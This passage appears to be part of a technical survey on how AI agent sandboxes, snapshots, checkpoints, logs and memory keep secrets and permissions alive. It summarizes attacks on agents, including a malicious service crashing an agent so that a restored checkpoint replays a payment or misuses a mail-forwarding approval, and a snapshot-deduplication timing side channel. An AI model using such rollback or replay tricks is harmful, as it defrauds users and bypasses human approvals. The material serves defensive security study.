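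The reused environment keeps the objects that are slow to create: the network namespace (the container's private view of the network) with its virtual network device, most of the mounted file systems, and the control group that limits processor and memory use. Firewall rules, routing tables and traffic statistics stay with the network namespace.

Huang and colleagues argue that these remnants expose no data from the earlier function. Many functions, including all those they tested, never change the network configuration, so they leave the rules and routes as they were. For functions that do change it, or that need extreme security, they recommend building a new network environment from scratch.

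The argument is mostly sound for the functions tested, which do jobs such as rotating images and ranking web pages. The statistics are a small exception, since a count of bytes received depends on what earlier functions did, though it reveals very little. The argument is harder to apply to agents. An agent chooses its own commands as it runs, so an operator can't know in advance that it won't change the network settings, and a leftover route could point the next user to an internal server. The evaluation also doesn't test the argument, since it measures speed and memory use and includes no attempt to recover an earlier function's data.

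For agents that need a web browser, Huang and colleagues add a riskier kind of sharing, in which about ten agents use one browser, each with its own tabs. They acknowledge that agents could unintentionally share cookies, and they limit the design to agents that don't handle sensitive data. A login cookie is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. If the browser keeps running after an agent finishes, that agent's logins could still work for whichever agent connects next.

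### Cleaning by list, or starting from a clean copy

Unlike TrEnv-X, *SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) doesn't specify what its cleanup removes. The paper describes a system that produces practice tasks for coding agents by planting bugs in real software and running the tests. Each planted bug gets its own short-lived container, because leftover build products, modified dependency files and cached packages could silently corrupt the next result. To save time, the system also keeps a warm pool of sandboxes that it lends out and takes back "after cleanup". The team maintains that this does not weaken the separation, but a cleanup script could easily miss any of these three kinds of leftovers.

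Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, used both approaches in one experiment to test whether personal agents write down a user's claims and rely on them later. For each run, they restored a sandbox from a frozen clean baseline and discarded it afterwards, so nothing could pass between runs inside the sandbox. Each run included two chats in the same workspace. Between the chats, they cleaned by list, wiping the conversation history, temporary tool outputs and runtime cache. They kept the agent's notes to test whether the agent would rely on them in the second chat.

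When the agent had saved the claim in its notes, its answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it hadn't. Some of that gap may exist because an agent that readily accepts a claim is more likely both to save it and to repeat it. When the researchers edited one model's notes, its failure rate fell from 36.3% to 30.3% in one of the two agent frameworks, a much smaller difference. The claims were opinions and habits, not passwords, but the result is direct evidence that an agent's own notes can survive a wipe that looks careful and change what the agent does next, and a note could just as easily contain a token.

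The two approaches miss different things:

| Leftover | Cleaning by list | Rebuilding from an image |
|---|---|---|
| File in the usual working directory | Removes it | Removes it |
| File or setting in a place nobody thought of | Misses it | Removes it |
| Key that a setup script wrote before the operator saved the image | Removes it only if the list includes that file | Brings it back every time |
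| Malicious code hidden in the image | Usually misses it | Brings it back every time |
| Data on an attached volume or in a shared browser | Removes it only if the list includes it | Misses it |

Rebuilding is still the better default for an agent that runs arbitrary commands, but it shifts the risk to the image used for each rebuild. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* describes how an attacker could have poisoned the images GitHub uses to start its runners, so that every new runner would have been compromised from the start.

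### When several tenants can share a prepared image

Providers would like to prepare one snapshot and start every customer's machine from it. (Saved copies of a user's own session raise different problems.) *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026), which presents an operating system design for serverless platforms, describes when such sharing is safe. The snapshot must contain no customer's code and no system state that a customer's code could have influenced, such as the state of a just-in-time compiler, which adapts to the programs it runs. Each machine must also reset its sources of randomness after it starts from the snapshot. Otherwise two customers' machines could produce the same supposedly random numbers, and possibly the same encryption keys.

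Nanvix meets the condition by putting device drivers and networking in a separate virtual machine that runs no tenant-specific code, so every customer's copy can start from the same generic snapshot. Once running, each copy serves only one tenant. A Codex cache would fail the condition because it contains the customer's repository and any changes the setup script made. OpenAI shares the cache only among users of the same environment, which keeps companies separate but doesn't isolate colleagues who share an environment.

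Shared storage can leak information even when no tenant can read another's files. Platforms that start virtual machines from snapshots cache recently used pieces of those snapshots on each server, and they could save space by storing identical pieces once for all tenants. *SnapShare* (Kondrashov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker guesses what a page of the victim's memory contains and puts the same page in their own snapshot. When the attacker's machine starts on the same server, it fetches the page. If the page arrives quickly, a copy was already there, which suggests that the victim has that content. A slow fetch from remote storage suggests that the guess was wrong. Encrypting the stored data does not hide the timing difference, and the cached copy might well remain after the victim's sandbox is destroyed.

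The attack can only confirm guesses about what a page contains. Because the whole 4 KB page has to match, it would work best on largely predictable content, such as a standard file with one short unknown field. A long random token has too many possible values to try. The risk is serious enough that AWS Lambda shares nothing between different tenants' snapshots. This takes significantly more storage, because about 70% of a typical snapshot is common infrastructure such as the operating system.

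SnapShare recovers most of that space by sharing a page only if it exactly matches one from a source the provider has approved. Every other page stays private to its tenant, even if two tenants have identical copies. SnapShare used 39% less remote storage and 38% less space on each server than a system that keeps tenants fully separate. Kondrashov and colleagues exclude secrets inside approved images from their guarantees. If an operator approved an image with a registry key left in a configuration file, the page with the key would match an approved source, and SnapShare would share it like any other page from that image.

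## What do snapshots, pauses and checkpoints preserve?

Platforms save a prepared image before a customer's work begins. Many also save a sandbox partway through a task or at its end, so that the agent can pause, undo a mistake or try several approaches from the same point. These later copies contain the secrets the sandbox held at the time, and they often outlast the sandbox. Restoring one can also give an agent back a permission it has already used.

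A snapshot may save only a sandbox's disk, or both its disk and its memory. Pausing a sandbox means stopping and saving it to continue later. A checkpoint is a saved point in the agent's work. It may cover only the conversation, only the project's files, or the whole machine.

### What each snapshot file contains

Suppose the operator takes a snapshot of the coding agent's microVM while the import script is processing the customer spreadsheet. With Firecracker, it works like this:

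1. Pause the machine. Firecracker stops the virtual processors, so nothing inside changes while it saves.
2. Write out the memory. Firecracker copies the guest's memory into a file. This file contains the registry key, which is in the environment of the running processes, and the customer rows that the script has loaded.
3. Write out the device state. A second file records the virtual processors and devices. It should contain few secrets, though a processor register could hold part of a key that the machine was using at that moment.
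4. Copy the disk. Firecracker leaves this to the operator. The disk contains the spreadsheet and the Git token, which is in the repository's settings.
5. Resume the original machine or destroy it. The snapshot files stay where they are in either case.

The memory file also includes pages that programs have released but Linux hasn't yet cleared, so it may contain rows of customer data from a script that finished ten minutes earlier. A block-by-block copy of the disk can also include files the agent deleted.

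Programmers sometimes keep a secret only in memory so that it never reaches a disk. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper about AWS Lambda, points out that a snapshot defeats this precaution by copying memory to storage. Zeroing the sandbox's memory at teardown doesn't erase that copy, just as it doesn't erase memory that was swapped to disk. Firecracker doesn't encrypt a snapshot's memory file or manage its lifetime, and its documentation says the operator is responsible for both.

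Restoring a snapshot took as little as 4 milliseconds in the paper's experiments because Firecracker reads the memory file piece by piece, as the restored machine needs it. The operator therefore has to keep the file for as long as the restored machine runs, even after the original sandbox has been destroyed.

The restored machine's clock also resumes from the time of the snapshot and stays behind until something corrects it. A program that checks a token's expiry against that clock could treat an expired token as valid, although the server receiving the token would normally check its own clock and reject it.

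### Full and filesystem-only snapshots

The sandbox provider E2B offers two kinds of snapshot. A full snapshot, the default, saves the filesystem and memory, so every process continues from where it stopped. A filesystem-only snapshot doesn't save memory, so a resumed sandbox reboots from its disk.

For the coding agent, a filesystem-only snapshot would leave out the customer rows in the script's memory, and also the registry key if nothing had written it to a file. It would still contain the spreadsheet and the Git token, because both are on the disk. The snapshot would therefore preserve less sensitive data, but an operator who chooses this mode for security should know which secrets are in files.

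The filesystem-only setting applies to a single pause. If an operator resumes the sandbox and later pauses it again without repeating the setting, E2B takes a full snapshot. The practical reasons to prefer full snapshots are that a sandbox paused in filesystem-only mode takes several seconds to reboot and can't wake automatically when a request arrives, because no process is waiting to answer it.

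Other providers save different things. Daytona, which now offers microVMs as well as containers, saves memory, processes and open connections when a customer pauses a microVM. The *Snapshots* documentation from Vercel, a web-hosting company that also runs sandboxes, describes saving the filesystem and installed packages. It's best to check the provider's own documentation, because papers can contradict it. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes E2B's snapshots as leaving out live memory, but E2B's documentation lists memory as included by default.

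### Removing secrets before saving

Software can also remove secrets as it takes the snapshot. TanStack's *What a Snapshot Stores* describes how an open-source toolkit for building agents does this. The toolkit's portable snapshots contain only ordinary files. By default, they leave out `.git` directories and files whose names start with `.env`, where developers often keep keys. If the toolkit has been given the values of secrets, it overwrites those values with zero bytes in the remaining files before storing anything.

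This would work fairly well for the coding agent's credentials. Excluding `.git` would remove the Git token along with the repository's settings. If the registry key was in a configuration file elsewhere, the toolkit would blank it out, as long as the operator had registered it as a secret. The program that restores the snapshot would then have to supply the key again.

But the toolkit can replace only values it knows. If the agent logged in to a website during the task and saved a new session token, the toolkit wouldn't recognize it. It would also miss customer rows, which aren't on any list of secrets. Even a known key can be missed if it's stored in a different form. Web requests commonly encode passwords in Base64, which turns `key-1234` into `a2V5LTEyMzQ=`, and a search for the original characters wouldn't find it.

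An operator can also weaken the filter by accident. A custom exclusion list replaces TanStack's default list, so an operator who excludes one more directory without copying the defaults puts `.git` and the `.env` files back into the snapshot.

Replacing bytes in a memory image is harder, because a running program may need the value as soon as it resumes. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposes a Linux setting that lets a program mark pages of its own memory for the kernel to wipe before a snapshot. After the restore, the program fetches the secret again from its original source. This avoids guessing what a secret looks like, but every program that handles the secret has to support this method. A coding agent runs ordinary tools such as package managers, which may keep copies of the secret in unmarked memory.

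### How snapshots and forks multiply copies

On some platforms, stopping a sandbox creates a snapshot. Vercel does this by default whenever a session ends, whether the customer stops it or it runs out of time. Deleting the sandbox later doesn't delete its snapshots, which by default expire 30 days after they were last used to start a sandbox. A forgotten key in a regularly used snapshot could therefore last indefinitely. Customers can set a shorter expiry, keep only the latest few snapshots, or choose a sandbox that discards its files when it stops.

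E2B's *Create snapshot* also notes that snapshots outlast the original sandbox. One reason is that E2B and Vercel both let customers start many sandboxes from a single snapshot, which is called forking. Deleting the snapshot along with one sandbox could disrupt the others.

The number of copies can grow quickly. Suppose the coding agent's harness takes a snapshot after each of five tool calls. It then starts four new sandboxes from the last snapshot to try different fixes, and pauses each of them once, which saves one more snapshot per sandbox. The spreadsheet is now in five sandboxes and nine snapshots, and destroying all the sandboxes leaves the nine copies in the snapshots.

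In general, if the harness takes $s$ snapshots of the original and $p$ snapshots of each of $f$ forks, then

$$\text{copies left} = s + fp,$$

which here is $5 + 4 \times 1 = 9$. If the agent forks repeatedly, the growth is exponential. Splitting every sandbox into four, three times in a row, produces $4^3 = 64$ sandboxes. Each starts with a copy of the spreadsheet, and the company can't revoke those copies as it could the Git token.

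Forks can share physical memory. TimeTravelContainer, the research system built by Guo and colleagues at Nvidia, lets forks share a page of memory until one of them changes it. This reduced memory use by 31% to 72% across several instances of a chip-design tool, but destroying one fork doesn't free a page that other forks still use. If the agent loaded the customer rows before the fork, they stay in memory until every fork that shares them has changed them or ended.

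Operators sometimes want to start many sandboxes from one snapshot. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots*, part of the Kubernetes project's documentation, describes preparing one sandbox and using its saved memory and files to start every sandbox in a warm pool. A credential left in the prepared sandbox would be copied into all of them. The recommended snapshot grouping for ordinary pausing is safer because it restores each sandbox only from its own snapshots.

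### Repeated randomness

Forks can also share secrets that didn't exist when the operator took the snapshot. Programs create keys and session identifiers with a random number generator, which is usually a fixed procedure that computes a long stream of numbers from a random starting value. The generator's internal state determines its next output. Two sandboxes restored from the same full snapshot start with the same state, so they can produce the same "random" numbers and use them to create identical keys.

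If both sandboxes use that number as a new key, destroying one of them does nothing to protect the other, because anyone who obtained the first sandbox's key has the second's as well. Encryption can fail even without a stolen key. Many ciphers generate a stream of bits from a key and a number that the program must never use twice with that key (a nonce), then combine the stream with the message. If two forks use the same key and nonce for messages $P_1$ and $P_2$, the encrypted messages are

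$$C_1 = P_1 \oplus k \quad \text{and} \quad C_2 = P_2 \oplus k,$$

where $k$ is the shared stream and $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit. An eavesdropper can combine the two to get $C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2$, with no trace of $k$. If the eavesdropper knows one message, perhaps because it's a standard greeting from a server, the other follows immediately.

Linux can fix part of this. According to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, Firecracker gives each restored machine a new random identifier and notifies the guest's kernel. Kernels from version 5.18 onward use the identifier to restart their random number generator, though ARM machines need a newer kernel or a patched one. There is a brief gap between the machine resuming and the generator restarting. From version 6.8, a program can wait for a signal that the generator has restarted.

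The kernel can't restart random number generators that programs run themselves, and Firecracker's developers know of no general solution for those. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, which covers a service that starts many microVMs from one saved image, tells customers to generate secrets only after a microVM has started. AWS also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, that works safely with snapshots.

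The simplest precaution is to restore each snapshot only once. Firecracker's documentation describes this as secure if the original machine terminates without running again after the snapshot. This works for pausing an agent, but it rules out forking.

### What agent frameworks save

Many agents have checkpoints that don't involve the sandbox provider, because the framework that runs the agent, or the coding tool itself, saves a record of the work so far. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such systems in *Safe to Resume?* and described five in detail. These were LangGraph and CrewAI, which are frameworks for building agents; Hermes, a general-purpose agent; Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor; and E2B. The entries below follow the paper's account from August 2026, with later documentation for E2B.

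| System | What it saves | When it saves | How long it keeps checkpoints by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps, once a developer turns saving on | No limit |
| CrewAI | Inputs, task outputs, progress and agents' memory | After each completed task | No limit unless the developer sets one |
| Hermes | Project files, except any over 10 MB | Before it edits a file or runs a command it recognizes as destructive, once a user turns checkpoints on | Up to 20 per project and 500 MB in total |
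| Cline | All files in the workspace | After file changes and terminal commands | No limit |
| E2B | Files and memory, or files only | When the developer's program requests it | Until somebody deletes them |

If the coding agent ran on LangGraph, the failing customer rows it printed would be in the saved messages and would remain after the operator destroyed the sandbox, because LangGraph keeps its checkpoints in a database outside the sandbox. LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, advises developers to prune old checkpoints or set a retention policy, but it presents this as a way to reduce delays and storage costs. On its hosted platform, developers can set an expiry time after which LangChain deletes a conversation and all its checkpoints. With CrewAI, each checkpoint can be a separate, human-readable file, which makes it easier to debug the agent and to search for customer data.

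Cline keeps its checkpoints in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own. Wu and colleagues note that this repository includes files that the user's repository doesn't track. Developers often leave a file out of Git to keep keys or personal data out of the project's permanent history. Unless Cline's own filters exclude that file, Cline saves it in the checkpoints, which remain after the user closes the editor. Deleting the file from the project wouldn't remove it from earlier checkpoints.

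Deleting checkpoints can also be a reasonable default. Inspect, a program for testing AI models from the British government's AI Security Institute, deletes its checkpoints once an evaluation finishes successfully, unless the user asks to keep them. An evaluation that fails could still leave its checkpoints behind.

### Permissions that return after a rewind

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state, but everything outside the checkpoint stays as it is. An agent that has used a single-use approval may get the approval back without any memory of having used it.

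*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to delete a customer's data. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token, which it uses to delete the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, when it still held the token, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. If the server checks only the token's signature, it accepts the request, and the manager appears to have approved a deletion they never saw.

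The test used the coding tool Claude Code, running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and connected to simulated outside services. With stateless checking, the approval service accepted the reused token in both attempts. It refused every reuse when it kept a record of used tokens.

Two trials are enough here, though they would normally be far too few, because a server that checks only a signature cannot distinguish a first use from a second. The experiment does not measure how many real approval services work this way.

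A second experiment tested whether a restored agent would repeat an action. The agent transferred money through a simulated bank, which rejected any request that reused a reference number. The researchers then restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent sent the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank treated it as a new payment. Duplicate payments occurred in all 10 restores and in none of the 10 runs without a restore.

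A result of ten out of ten is still consistent with a true rate of around 70%, and the researchers used only one model. The mechanism is plausible, though, because language models rarely write exactly the same request twice. A malicious payee who controls a service the agent consults after paying could deliberately crash the agent to trigger the restore and collect the payment again.

Zheng and colleagues propose a defense, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and record every action the agent can't undo. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the record. If the request repeated an earlier one, ACRFence would return the old result without performing the action again. If the request differed in substance, for example by naming a new recipient, ACRFence would block it until somebody explicitly started a new branch of the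 task. If the request included a token the agent had already used, ACRFence would warn the agent before the request went out. The researchers haven't built any of this. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it, so the record of used tokens is the only protection their experiments support.

That record can also revert to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that companies use to store and issue secrets. A user had used a single-use token to create a snapshot of Vault's database. After a restore, the token reappeared and the user could not revoke it, presumably because Vault had saved the database before removing the token. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that used credentials return in real infrastructure. However, it is one user's report, and the restored system was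 the issuer, not an agent. The report shows that stateful checking depends on the issuer not restoring an old copy of its own records.

An approval can even work several times without a rewind. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested agent frameworks using scripted programs and no language model. In one test, a task waited for a person's approval, and several processes tried to continue it at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, and in the other four at least 93% did. When the processes tried one after another, the approval worked only once. Khan fixed the problem by making each process claim the approval in shared storage before continuing, which let only one through.

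### How often restored agents rely on outdated facts

Zheng and colleagues tested a few scenarios designed to go wrong. To find out how often similar problems arise in ordinary tasks, Wu and colleagues took 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks, covering areas such as programming, system administration and databases. They ran each task on the five systems in the table above, for a total of 1,735 executions.

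For each execution, software based on the model DeepSeek-v4 recorded what the agent did, worked out which later steps depended on which earlier facts, and listed possible failures. It then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint to see whether those failures actually occurred. The researchers also labeled every case by hand, and 98.7% of the failures that the software reported were real. They found five kinds:

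| Failure | Example from the paper | Executions affected |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent remembers validating a file, but recovery brings back an unvalidated one | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different times | The conversation is from after a test, the files from before the fix | 489 (28.2%) |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes an employee who has left | 198 (11.4%) |
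| The agent acts differently the second time | A random sample of tests misses a defect that the first sample caught | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| The agent forgets something it did outside | The agent creates a cloud credential, then loses the record of it | 40 (2.3%) |

Wu and colleagues counted a fact as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its result. This definition is broad, so the high percentages don't mean that two thirds of restored agents were open to attack. The researchers built attacks from a sample of 30 failures, and all 30 worked, but they assumed that the agent had already loaded instructions written by the attacker.

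Outdated permissions mostly fall under the third and fifth kinds. In one demonstration, a user authorized Cline to set up mail forwarding on a disposable test mailbox. Cline did so, then switched to the user's real mailbox for a harmless check. A malicious service caused an error, and the user restored the task to the point just before the forwarding request. The restored task referred to the test mailbox, but the mail server was still set to the real one, so the agent used the permission for the test mailbox to forward the user's real email.

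The fifth kind can leave behind a credential that nobody knows about. Suppose an agent asks a cloud service for a new key and crashes before saving the key's identifier. After the restore, it has no record of the request, so it asks again and receives a second key. It later cancels the second key, but the first stays active.

The 2.3% figure probably understates this risk for agents that handle credentials, because few of the test tasks made lasting changes to outside services. Wu and colleagues separately tested 96 small workflows that did make such changes, including payments, messages and updates to online resources, and caused a crash between the action and the checkpoint save. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 when the agent acted first and saved afterwards. It went wrong in 93 when the agent saved first, because the restored agent could then skip an action that had never happened.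 These rates apply only to crashes between the two steps, but they show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem. The researchers recommend help from the outside service, such as a fixed identifier that lets it recognize a repeated request.

E2B's full snapshots avoided the first two kinds of failure because they save files and memory together. But for operators, reliable recovery conflicts with confidentiality, because the snapshot that restores an agent most faithfully also stores the most of its secrets. Even that snapshot can't return systems outside the sandbox to the state they were in when it was taken.

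## Which copies of secrets and sensitive data lie outside the sandbox?

Saving a snapshot of a sandbox also saves any secrets in it. Other copies of secrets leave the sandbox as ordinary text while the agent is working and end up in systems that the sandbox's operator may not control. Deleting the sandbox and all its snapshots doesn't remove those copies.

### Where one printed file goes

Suppose the company's package manager reads the registry key from a configuration file. An installation fails, and the coding agent prints the file to find out why. The key can then reach all of these places:

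| Place | How the key gets there | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The harness collects the command's output | The harness's operator; it normally goes when the harness stops |
| Model's context | The harness sends the output to the model, and again with later requests | Whoever runs the model |
| Session log | The harness records the output | The operator, or the customer of a hosted agent |
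| Monitoring service | The harness exports a record of the tool call | The company, under that service's rules |
| Model provider's retained data | The provider keeps requests, for example to detect misuse | The provider, on its own schedule |
| Long-term memory | The agent saves a note for later tasks | The company, if it can find the note |
| Commit or output file | The agent copies the setting into a script or report | The owner of the repository or file, but not of copies that others have downloaded |

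Routine debugging can copy a secret into session logs. *SlotGuard* (2026), a paper about removing private values from transcripts before they reach a model provider, describes an audit of session logs that found an Azure OpenAI key. A debugging command had listed the running processes, and one process's command line included the key as a fallback value. A scanner that looks only for standalone keys or for `api_key=` followed by a value could easily miss it.

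The company may also have chosen some of these destinations itself. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers can export records of their agents' activity to a monitoring service. That service's retention and access rules then apply to the exported copy, so deleting the session at Anthropic wouldn't remove it.

### Archiving and deleting a hosted session

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, stores conversation history, sandbox state and outputs on its servers by design. The *Claude Managed Agents overview* states that transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. A session goes idle when its work is done and waits for more input, so finishing a task doesn't start any cleanup.

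According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, archiving a session prevents new events but preserves its history. Deleting a session permanently removes its record, events and sandbox, along with any files it produced. The company therefore has to delete the session to remove the printed key from Anthropic's log.

Even then, files that the company uploaded through Anthropic's separate file service remain, as do the agent's memory stores and vaults (separate stores for credentials). If the company uploaded the customer spreadsheet that way, it has to delete that file too.

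The customer can't delete a session while it is running, and must first interrupt the agent and wait for the session to go idle. Even then, deletion may return an error if the agent has started a background workflow, so a cleanup program has to check the response and retry if deletion failed.

When an agent in a sandbox hosted by OpenAI finishes a turn, OpenAI saves unchangeable copies of the files in a designated output folder. Customers can still download these copies after the sandbox expires. If the coding agent wrote a diagnostic report in that folder and quoted the configuration file, the key in that file would outlast the sandbox. OpenAI advises customers to save the outputs they need before deleting the session, which implies that deleting the session also removes these copies.

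OpenAI can refuse to delete a session while setup or execution is finishing. It recommends waiting and retrying a limited number of times. If a program reaches that limit and exits, the session remains unless someone notices and deletes it. Disconnecting doesn't help because it closes the event stream without cancelling the task. The sandbox itself becomes eligible for deletion after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals.

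GitHub keeps logs of its cloud agents' sessions outside the sandbox, and anyone can view those from work on public repositories. The logs include each tool call with its arguments and result. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 635,886 sessions, including archived tasks, from 40,565 popular public repositories. Every session ran in a fresh sandbox. The researchers published the whole dataset for download, so a developer who deletes a log now can't remove the copies. They did not report searching for secrets. Most of the text probably came from code that was already public, but a command's output can include data that was never in the repository.

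### How long providers keep data

Retention periods vary a lot between features of the same service. These are Anthropic's, for business customers, as of late 2026:

| Data | Default retention |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs sent through the API | Up to 30 days |
| Data in code-execution containers | Up to 30 days |
| Managed Agents transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they reach a set expiry |
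| Claude Code transcripts that a user chooses to share as feedback | Up to 6 months |
| Sessions that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Transcripts from employees' machines, available through the Compliance API | 6 years |

The first row comes from Anthropic's privacy center, which lists exceptions for legal duties and enforcement of its usage policy. Anthropic's developer documentation instead says that conversation content isn't retained by default, except for certain models. Because the two sources differ, it's safer to plan for 30 days of retention.

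The Compliance API, in the last row, lets an organization review how its staff use Claude, and it can include transcripts of sessions that ran on their own computers. Unless the organization sets a shorter retention period, a key that the agent printed during a session on a laptop in 2026 could still be in a stored transcript in 2032.

Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the response. The terms exclude Anthropic's code-execution tool, and they exclude Managed Agents unless the customer hosts the service itself. Using an excluded feature usually produces no error, so a developer could move the coding agent to Managed Agents and lose the protection without noticing. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep flagged content and anything the law requires, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers.

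Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models, unless it expressly authorizes an exception. Zero retention at the model provider does not affect the session log or monitoring service kept by the company running the agent.

### Transcripts on a developer's machine

Many developers run coding agents on their own computers, where there may be no sandbox to destroy and the agent's history stays on the disk. techscrapheart (2026) developed a free tool that searches the history files of ten coding agents for secrets, and complains that people clean their shell history while their "agent history grows forever". The tool replaces the secrets it finds, but it backs up each file first, so the user has to delete the backups too. It also can't retract anything the agent has sent to a model provider.

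Claude Code users who agree to share a session as feedback create one more copy. Before the upload, Anthropic removes keys and tokens that match known patterns but leaves the rest of the file contents unchanged. This might remove the registry key, but the failing customer rows would still be uploaded.

Settings files can also hold secrets. Claude Code asks before it runs an unfamiliar command. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), choosing "allow always" saves the exact command in a hidden file in the project's folder. If the command contains a key, the key is saved too, and a developer may publish the file with the project.

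Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security firm Apiiro traced 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories to this feature and related files. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) lists 1,122 secrets in local settings files and 1,160 in Git history, shared settings and chat transcripts. These total 2,282, so the two articles presumably count somewhat different things. Apiiro sells security products for AI agents and benefits from attention to the problem. Its count shows that such leaks occur, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many repositories it searched.

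### How often agents' records contain secrets

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, come closest to measuring the credentials left behind by ordinary work. They searched every transcript from GitHub's Copilot agent on one developer's workstation, 45 sessions between April and October 2026. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 16 sessions (36%), in 1,326 of about 102,000 records. Only 208 of these matched a token format with high confidence, and they came from five distinct tokens.

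So one token can leave dozens of copies. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were prompts from the developer. Another 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were arguments it passed to tools, so the agent was repeating secrets it had already seen. These three categories account for every record, so none were tool results. The transcripts may not have stored command output, in which case the search would have missed the configuration file in the running example. The developer was also one of the two researchers, who both work at Intel, and 45 sessions from one person can't support an estimate for developers generally.

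*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports that in 1,758 sessions, or 0.76% of its collection, users pasted identifiers of live systems, such as internal server names, into their prompts. It also found that users pasted credentials from configuration files, typically so that an agent could continue a failed run. The 0.76% covers only the identifiers, so it isn't the share of sessions with leaked credentials.

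*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025 and an 81% rise in leaked keys for AI services. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files that connect agents to tools, of which 2,117 were valid. People wrote many of the commits behind the 28.65 million figure, so it doesn't measure what agents leak.

Companies that sell secret detection produce much of this evidence. One of them, GitGuardian, reported 23.8 million secrets in public commits from 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls this count "a vendor measurement, not a census", because the total depends on what the detectors recognize and how they treat duplicates, and a detected secret may no longer work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* states that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at roughly twice the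 usual rate, a claim that calls for similar caution because Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents.

Some developers publish whole conversations with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of disagreements between developers and agents, found 14,789 exported chat histories in 1,441 public repositories. Developers may publish them deliberately, and others may find them useful, but noticing a key in a long transcript requires reading it closely.

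### When an agent remembers

A transcript contains the original text, which the company can search for, but long-term memory may contain a rewritten version. If the coding agent notes that "imports fail for the Danish customer with two accounts", a search for that customer's name won't find the note.

According to *FORGETMENOT* (2026), commercial agents recall information from a dedicated memory module and from past chats. Users delete the two separately, so information deleted from one may remain in the other. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files with a tracked history, which developers can roll back or redact. The log shows which session a memory came from, which should make cleanup easier. But an earlier version of a file could still contain a customer's details unless somebody redacts the history as well.

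Information from the session log can also enter memory after a task has ended. Anthropic describes Dreaming, a feature of Managed Agents, as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and extracts patterns into memory. Anthropic doesn't report that Dreaming copies secrets, but if it saved a customer detail, deleting the session would not remove that detail, because memory stores are separate from sessions.

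Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents' persistent state and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on discarding it. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) notes that Mem0, a widely used memory layer, leaves consistent deletion to the application. A newer test, *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), deletes a source record and then lets an auditor question the agent to see whether the information is still recoverable. The auditor can't look inside the memory, so a good result would show that the agent no longer reveals the information, but a copy could still exist.

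*Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes a stronger method based on cryptographic erasure. Its system, Linera, records which memories came from which messages. To forget a message, it destroys the keys for the message and everything derived from it, which also makes copies in backups unreadable. Useful memories are lost too, so the paper advises developers to keep the context small whenever an agent writes a memory. The method assumes that Linera has access to the whole prompt, which would be false if a tool read the memory by another route. The experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents.

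### Keeping an audit trail while erasing data

Keeping the session log outside the sandbox lets a failed agent resume and protects the log as evidence. Pluto Security (2026), a security firm that tested Managed Agents from inside the sandbox, points out that a compromised sandbox can't alter the log. The firm recommends that organizations relying on the log for compliance or investigations archive sessions and restrict who can delete them. Archiving helps auditors, but it also preserves the customer rows indefinitely.

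The log can also help with cleanup. If the company deletes it immediately, nobody can check whether the agent printed the registry key, which would mean the key needs replacing. It makes more sense to search the log for exposed credentials, cancel them, and then delete the entries the company doesn't need.

Legal duties to keep logs can conflict with duties to erase personal data. Khan and Kumar K S note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, while the EU's data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay". A coding agent that repairs an import script may not count as high-risk, but its log could still contain personal data.

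Tamper-evident logs make the conflict concrete. In the design that Khan and Kumar K S propose, the hash (a short fingerprint) of each event $e_i$ also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

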